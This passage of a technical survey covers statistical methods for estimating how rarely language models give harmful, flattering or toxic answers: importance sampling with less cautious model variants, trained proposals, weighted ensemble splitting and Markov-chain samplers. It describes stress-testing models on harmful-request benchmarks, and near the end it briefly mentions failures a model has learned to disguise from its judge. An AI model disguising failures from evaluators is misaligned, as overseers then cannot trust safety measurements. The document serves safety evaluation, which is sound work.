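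Importance sampling has worked well on larger models when failures share a simple cause. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, using about 100,000 versions of each problem. A version counted as a failure if the model's majority answer over several attempts was wrong. In one problem, about 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the value 35, because the model repeatedly miscalculated $35\times43$. The cross-entropy method can learn to choose that value more often, even though its proposal, like that of ITGIS, fills each blank independently. On this problem it needed 156 times fewer model calls than naive Monte Carlo for the same precision.

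The gain depends on how concentrated the failures are. On another problem, increasing the number of votes from 4 to 16 removed many of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's random mistakes, and the saving rose from 3.7-fold to 16-fold. Kim and colleagues cap the weights by mixing nominal draws into the proposal. Their method still has to find its first failures by chance, because the proposal is updated only from wrong answers, with no intermediate thresholds, and a batch without failures leaves it unchanged. At a failure rate of $10^{-5}$, finding the first failure takes 100,000 problems on average. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, and the rates they estimated precisely were about one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. Their comparison also includes only settings in which the confidence intervals covered the reference value about as often as they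 should, and a tester without a reference value could not check this.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make small steps possible without access to the target model's activations. They draw a Gaussian vector with 200 components and use the token embeddings of a smaller surrogate model to turn it into a 40-token prompt. They then apply splitting to the Gaussian vector, using the length of the target model's answer as the margin. With 1,900 prompts, they estimated that GPT-5.4 responds to such prompts with at least 20,000 tokens 1.3% of the time. With 3,700 prompts, their estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort was 0.034%. Naive Monte Carlo with the same numbers of prompts would have found about 25 such answers from GPT-5.4 and one from Claude, so splitting helped mainly with the rarer event.

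In four tests on open models, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from naive Monte Carlo. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked against naive Monte Carlo. The prompts are strings of unrelated tokens. Changing the surrogate changed the nominal distribution, which shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Readers can use the estimates to compare models on the same random prompts, but not to judge how often users would receive such answers.

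## Language models: rare outputs for a given input

Because a language model draws each token of its answer at random, it can fail in a small fraction of its answers to the same input. If one answer in a million is harmful, a tester who samples a few answers will almost certainly miss it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day.

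The nominal distribution $f$ is now the target model's own distribution over answers $y$ to a fixed input $x$. A judge, usually another model, decides whether an answer is a failure, in which case $h(y) = 1$. The failure probability is

$$p = P_{y\sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl(h(y) = 1\bigr).$$

### Small mismatches multiply

The model writes an answer of $L$ tokens one at a time, so the importance weight has one factor per token:

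$$w(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{f(y_\ell\mid x, y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell\mid x, y_{<\ell})},$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the part of the answer before token $\ell$. Suppose a failing answer has 500 tokens, and each is 2% more likely under the target model than under the proposal. The weight is $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000, so the proposal produces this answer 20,000 times less often than the target does. If each ratio is 0.98 instead, the weight is about 0.00004. Two failing answers that the target gives equally often can therefore differ in weight by a factor of nearly 500 million.

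Mismatches in random directions do much less damage because they mostly cancel. If each ratio is 1.02 or 0.98 with equal probability, the mean squared weight is $(1+0.02^2)^{500} \approx 1.22$, which is close to the ideal value of 1. But the mean squared weight grows quickly with the size of the mismatch, because the mismatch is squared inside a power. Random mismatches of 10% give a mean squared weight of 145, and mismatches of 20% give about 330 million. The mean squared weight also grows with length. Over 10,000 tokens, which a long chain of reasoning can easily reach, the random 2% mismatch gives 55.

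A consistent mismatch is more dangerous in practice, because a proposal that gives slightly too little probability to one style of failure at every token will hardly ever produce it.

### A less cautious model as the proposal

For the proposal distribution, Angell and colleagues use a variant of the target model that writes much like the target but gives harmful answers more often. They tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

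The first of two controls that keep the weights manageable is the token-by-token defensive mixture described earlier. With a target share of a half, the weight of a 500-token answer can still reach $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$, so the mixture helps mainly by keeping the two models close together. Picking one of the two models at random, with equal probability, to generate the whole answer would limit the weight to 2.

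The second control switches back to sampling from the target model after the first few tokens. Every later ratio equals 1, so switching after 20 tokens leaves only 20 ratios that can affect the weight. A consistent 2% mismatch per token then gives a weight of 1.5 instead of 20,000. This works well if the opening largely determines whether the answer will be harmful.

Importance sampling gives a poor estimate when some harmful answers begin with an opening that the proposal rarely produces. Suppose the target opens with a refusal 99.99% of the time, and one in 10,000 of those answers then complies. The other 0.01% open helpfully and are always harmful. Each kind of opening contributes $10^{-4}$, so $p$ is $2\times10^{-4}$. A proposal that opens helpfully 99% of the time and samples the rest of the answer from the target produces about 990 of these harmful answers in 1,000 draws, all with the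 same weight. The estimate is $10^{-4}$, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 0.3%. Only one such run in 1,000 contains a refusal that turns into compliance, and its weight of about 100 adds 0.1 to the estimate.

Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy criterion on a tenth of the requests to choose the variant's strength, the mixing share and the switching point. They then apply these settings to all requests, although different requests may fail in different ways. In their tests, the chosen settings gave a lower mean squared error than the alternatives on every model. Making the variant less cautious produced more harmful answers but moved it further from the target.

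### How accurate the estimates were

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match naive Monte Carlo, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. At that probability, naive Monte Carlo with 500 samples would find no failure in 95% of runs. In the main comparison, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 naive samples.

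They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. At $p = 10^{-4}$, 10,000 naive samples contain one failure on average, and the exact 95% interval from a single failure runs from $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5.6\times10^{-4}$, so close agreement with the naive estimate would be partly luck. The comparison also excludes every request whose naive samples contained no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, these are 82% of the requests, including those for which a rare-event method would be most useful.

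Some of the published estimates are far too low to check against the references. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was $5\times10^{-12}$, whereas ten thousand naive samples without a failure would only show that the probability is below about $3\times10^{-4}$. An estimate this low means that every harmful answer in the run had a tiny weight. This can happen because harmful answers really are that rare, or because the proposal produces ones that the target would almost never generate and misses harmful answers that the target is more likely to generate.

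The evidence for high estimates is stronger. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, and found that the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For each request, they then used ordinary sampling to draw 100 answers to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer for 61% of these paraphrases, compared with 11% of the original requests.

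Because the wording matters so much, an estimate for a single request says little about deployment. A developer can combine estimates for many requests instead. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of requests have a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that $n$ new requests include one above $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 1% of requests exceed $\tau$, 300 new requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and predicted this chance well for the other 70%. They checked the predictions against further importance-sampling estimates, so the test would not detect an error common to both groups of estimates.

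### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. Failures are rare and therefore hard to find for training, so they train the copy to maximise a score that rises as the failure becomes more likely, even in texts where it does not occur. They use this score only for training, and identify failures in the final estimate with a separate yes-or-no test.

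The training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the target model. For each text, the penalty is $\lambda$ times

$$R(y) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{u} q(u\mid y_{<\ell})\,\log\frac{q(u\mid y_{<\ell})}{f(u\mid y_{<\ell})},$$

where $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Every step of every text therefore provides information about all possible next tokens, including texts without a failure. The effective sample size steers $\lambda$. When it falls below a target, $\lambda$ rises and holds the proposal closer to the original model. When it is above the target, $\lambda$ falls and allows the training to make failures more common. At first the effective sample size covers all texts. Once 10% of them are failures, it covers only the failures.

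A fixed penalty did worse than the adaptive one. When it was too weak, the proposal concentrated on a few ways of failing and the estimates were far too low, and when it was too strong, failures stayed rare. The adaptive penalty avoids both problems, but it cannot adjust for a kind of failure missing from the current batch.

The guiding score therefore has to cover all the important ways of failing to avoid under-coverage, but a score that is too broad wastes samples on harmless texts. In a small test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce one word and used it to estimate the probability of related events. The error grew both when other words also counted and when the text had to contain additional words.

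### Measuring error in orders of magnitude

As the two-sided example showed, the mean squared relative error is unstable when estimates are very skewed. It also favors methods that find nothing. For an event of probability $10^{-10}$, naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 draws has a mean squared relative error of $10^7$, because a single hit would give an estimate ten million times too high. A method that always returns zero has an error of exactly 1, so it scores ten million times better. Yang and colleagues found a real case of this. Among the tokens they compared, one with a probability near $10^{-10}$ had the worst estimates, mostly far too low, but the largest improvement in mean squared error.

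They therefore score methods by the 95th-percentile error mentioned earlier, which they call the quantile log error:

$$E_{0.95} = \text{95th percentile over repeated runs of } \left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p}\right|.$$

A value of 1 means that 95% of runs give an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate ten times too low counts the same as one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs gets an infinite value.

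### Results down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In the setting that was easiest to verify, a chosen token had to appear somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They could calculate the probability of this event without waiting for the token to appear, by adding up the probability of drawing it next at each step until it first occurs. For an event of probability $4\times10^{-9}$, about a million ordinary texts gave a reference value with a standard error of 0.74%, while counting appearances in the same texts would almost certainly have given zero.

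The table shows the samples needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of runs to come within a factor of ten. The last column compares total computing time, including training, with that of naive Monte Carlo:

| Event | Probability | Naive samples | Samples from the proposal | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 50 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,100 | 950 times |
| Three tokens in order, in 10 | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
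| Three tokens in any order, in 10 | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in order, in 10 | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

For single tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the average gain, with training included, stayed above 800 at every text length and accuracy level shown. The gain was much smaller for combinations of tokens. For common events, the training took far longer than naive sampling.

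On ten-token texts, training a proposal for a single token took as long as about 46,000 naive draws. Naive Monte Carlo comes within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs if at least one failure turns up in 95% of runs, which takes about $3/p$ draws per run. Training therefore saves time only when $p$ is below about $6.5\times10^{-5}$, or when the tester wants a more accurate estimate.

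With 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small events below $10^{-7}$ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. An estimate of $10^{-8}$ would typically be compatible with true probabilities from $7\times10^{-10}$ to $1.5\times10^{-7}$. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two models whose failure rates differ by a factor of three.

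The errors also suggest that the weights vary more than the effective sample size indicates. With 128 samples, if 30% are failures and the effective sample size of those failures is at its target of 10%, the variance formula gives a standard error of about 50%, so errors of a factor of 15 should be rare.

In these tests, the method used an unusually good score as guidance, the target token's own probability, which the model outputs at every step. Nobody has an equally direct score for a harmful plan or a destructive action by an agent. Even with this guidance, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small on ten-token texts. Yang and colleagues did not test texts longer than 50 tokens.

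### Splitting partial answers

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids a separate proposal by applying a form of splitting to partial answers. Liu and colleagues start $N$ answers, each with weight $1/N$, and let the target model extend them all. At regular checkpoints they take three steps:

1. Sort the partial answers into groups according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
2. Give each group about the same number of places, and fill them by drawing answers from the group in proportion to their weights.
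3. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look dangerous. Together they have 1% of the weight, but after the checkpoint their copies fill 500 of the 1,000 places, each with a weight of 0.00002. The other 990 share the remaining 500 places, each with a weight of about 0.002. The target model then continues all 1,000 answers, and the estimate is the total weight of those that end in failure.

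The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, because each group keeps its total weight. With $M$ equally sized groups, an answer counts at most $M$ times as much as a naive draw. But a bad grouping wastes most of the samples, and copies of the same partial answer are not independent.

The hard part is recognising a harmful answer early, because its first few words may look innocent. Liu and colleagues had the best results when they grouped early partial answers by the model's internal activations and later ones by the judge's score. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories and counted a toxic story as a failure. The reference probability of a toxic story was $1.2\times10^{-5}$, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. The best version reduced the variance by a factor of 2.2 compared with naive Monte Carlo and returned zero in 3% of runs, whereas naive Monte Carlo would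 do so in 84%. Grouping by the judge's score alone gave a higher variance than naive Monte Carlo.

The standard deviation of the best version was still about 1.6 times the true probability, so a single run gives little more than the probability's order of magnitude. The reference value was estimated from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, so its standard error is 28%. The test therefore cannot rank methods whose average estimates differ by a few per cent.

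Liu and colleagues also compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate:

| Failure probability | Average error, less cautious proposal | Average error, weighted ensemble | Spread between runs, weighted ensemble | Expected spread, naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
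| 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 27% | 62% |

Weighted ensemble sampling was more accurate in all three cases, but it clearly improved on naive Monte Carlo only in the rarest case. The results for the less cautious proposal are weak evidence of what a well-tuned one could do. In the first two cases, it produced harmful answers less often than the target model did, although a proposal is supposed to make them more common.

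Samples from weighted ensemble sampling remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from $4.4\times10^{-5}$ to $2.9\times10^{-4}$. Three of the four versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new value, and the fourth was off by 14%. Reusing samples from proposals built for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because those proposals seldom produced the milder outputs that now counted as failures.

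### Markov chains of answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, keep rewriting one complete answer. At each step, the sampler cuts the answer at a random position and generates a new ending. It accepts or rejects the result so that, in the long run, it visits answers in proportion to

$$q_\lambda(y) = \frac{f(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},$$

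where $\phi$ is a numerical score, such as how hard the text is to read, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the sampler favours extreme scores. If the target model writes the new ending and the length stays the same, the model's token probabilities cancel. The sampler then accepts a new answer with probability $\min(1, e^{-\lambda(\phi(y')-\phi(y))})$.

Dorman and colleagues run chains with several values of $\lambda$, because a strong bias is needed to reach rare answers and a weak one to connect them with ordinary answers. They combine the samples using the same weighting as the balance heuristic. The constants $Z(\lambda)$ are unknown, but each is an average that the combined samples can estimate, which gives a system of equations for the constants. The method needs no learned proposal, but errors in the constants carry over into the final probability.

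They demonstrated it on a model with eight million parameters, also trained on children's stories, by estimating how often the model writes text that is very hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability. No independent reference values exist for the far tails of these scores. In Yang and colleagues' test on GPT-2 Small, the sampler estimated a probability of $6.2\times10^{-4}$ to within 3%, but estimated $7.4\times10^{-6}$ for an event of probability $1.1\times10^{-5}$. It never found the three rarer tokens.

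That test may have used too weak a bias. Even at its strongest setting, the bias favoured a text only tenfold when the target token was ten times as likely at every step, and nobody tuned the settings for individual events. Stronger biases might have found rarer tokens, although chains under a strong bias can get stuck.

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, reduce the variance after sampling by using the probabilities of tokens that the model did not choose. Let $\phi(y_{<\ell})$ now be a guess, based on the partial answer, of the probability that it will end in failure. For ordinary samples from the target model, each answer contributes

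$$\phi(\varnothing) + \sum_{\ell}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(y_{\le\ell})\mid y_{<\ell}\bigr] - \phi(y_{<\ell})\Bigr),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty answer and the expectation runs over all possible next tokens. At the end of an answer, the actual outcome, 0 or 1, replaces the guess. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed guess and has zero variance if the guess is always right. If $\phi$ is 1 once a chosen token has appeared and 0 before, the formula becomes the one that Yang and colleagues used for their reference values.

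Good guesses are harder to find for general failures. Re and colleagues learned them from samples and reduced the variance of Dorman and colleagues' estimator by a median of 12%, about the same reduction as generating 900,000 more texts would have given.

### What each method assumes

The black-box method of Eshra and colleagues needs the least access to the model, but it estimates how often random prompts lead to extreme responses, not how often a single prompt does. The open models always chose their most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their providers' default random sampling, so their estimates reflect randomness in both the prompts and the sampling.

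Measuring response length requires no judge, but many responses can have exactly the same length, and Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that such ties can bias the estimate. The provider's safety filter also affects what they measure. It blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude, and about 30% of prompts by the last stage of splitting.

The methods differ mainly in the access they need and in how they recognise failure:

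| Method | Source of randomness | Access to the target model | Recognising failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious variant (Angell and colleagues) | Answers to one input | Weights and token probabilities | Yes-or-no judge, and examples of failures |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Answers to one input | Weights and token probabilities | Yes-or-no test, and a score that can guide training |
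| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Answers to one input | Continuing partial answers; activations for the best version | Numerical score, also for partial answers |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Answers to one input | Continuing partial answers | Numerical score for whole answers |
| Black-box splitting (Eshra and colleagues) | Mainly prompts | Sending prompts and reading responses | Numerical measure such as length |

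A developer can meet all these access requirements for its own model, but an outside tester of a commercial model often cannot obtain token probabilities or activations. A reliable judge may be harder to find, even for the developer. Suppose the true failure probability is $10^{-6}$ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The probability of a flagged answer is then about $10^{-4}$, so even a perfect sampling method would give an estimate about 100 times too high. A judge that misses a fifth of the failures makes the estimate only 20% too low, unless the missed failures are ones the model has learned to disguise.

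False alarms from the judge can also destabilise importance sampling. If the judge occasionally flags an ordinary refusal as a failure, a less cautious proposal will seldom produce that refusal, but the refusal will have a large weight when it appears. Most runs would miss the false alarms, and a few would greatly overestimate the failure probability. One misjudged answer can account for most of an estimate, so it is useful to read the answers with the largest weights.
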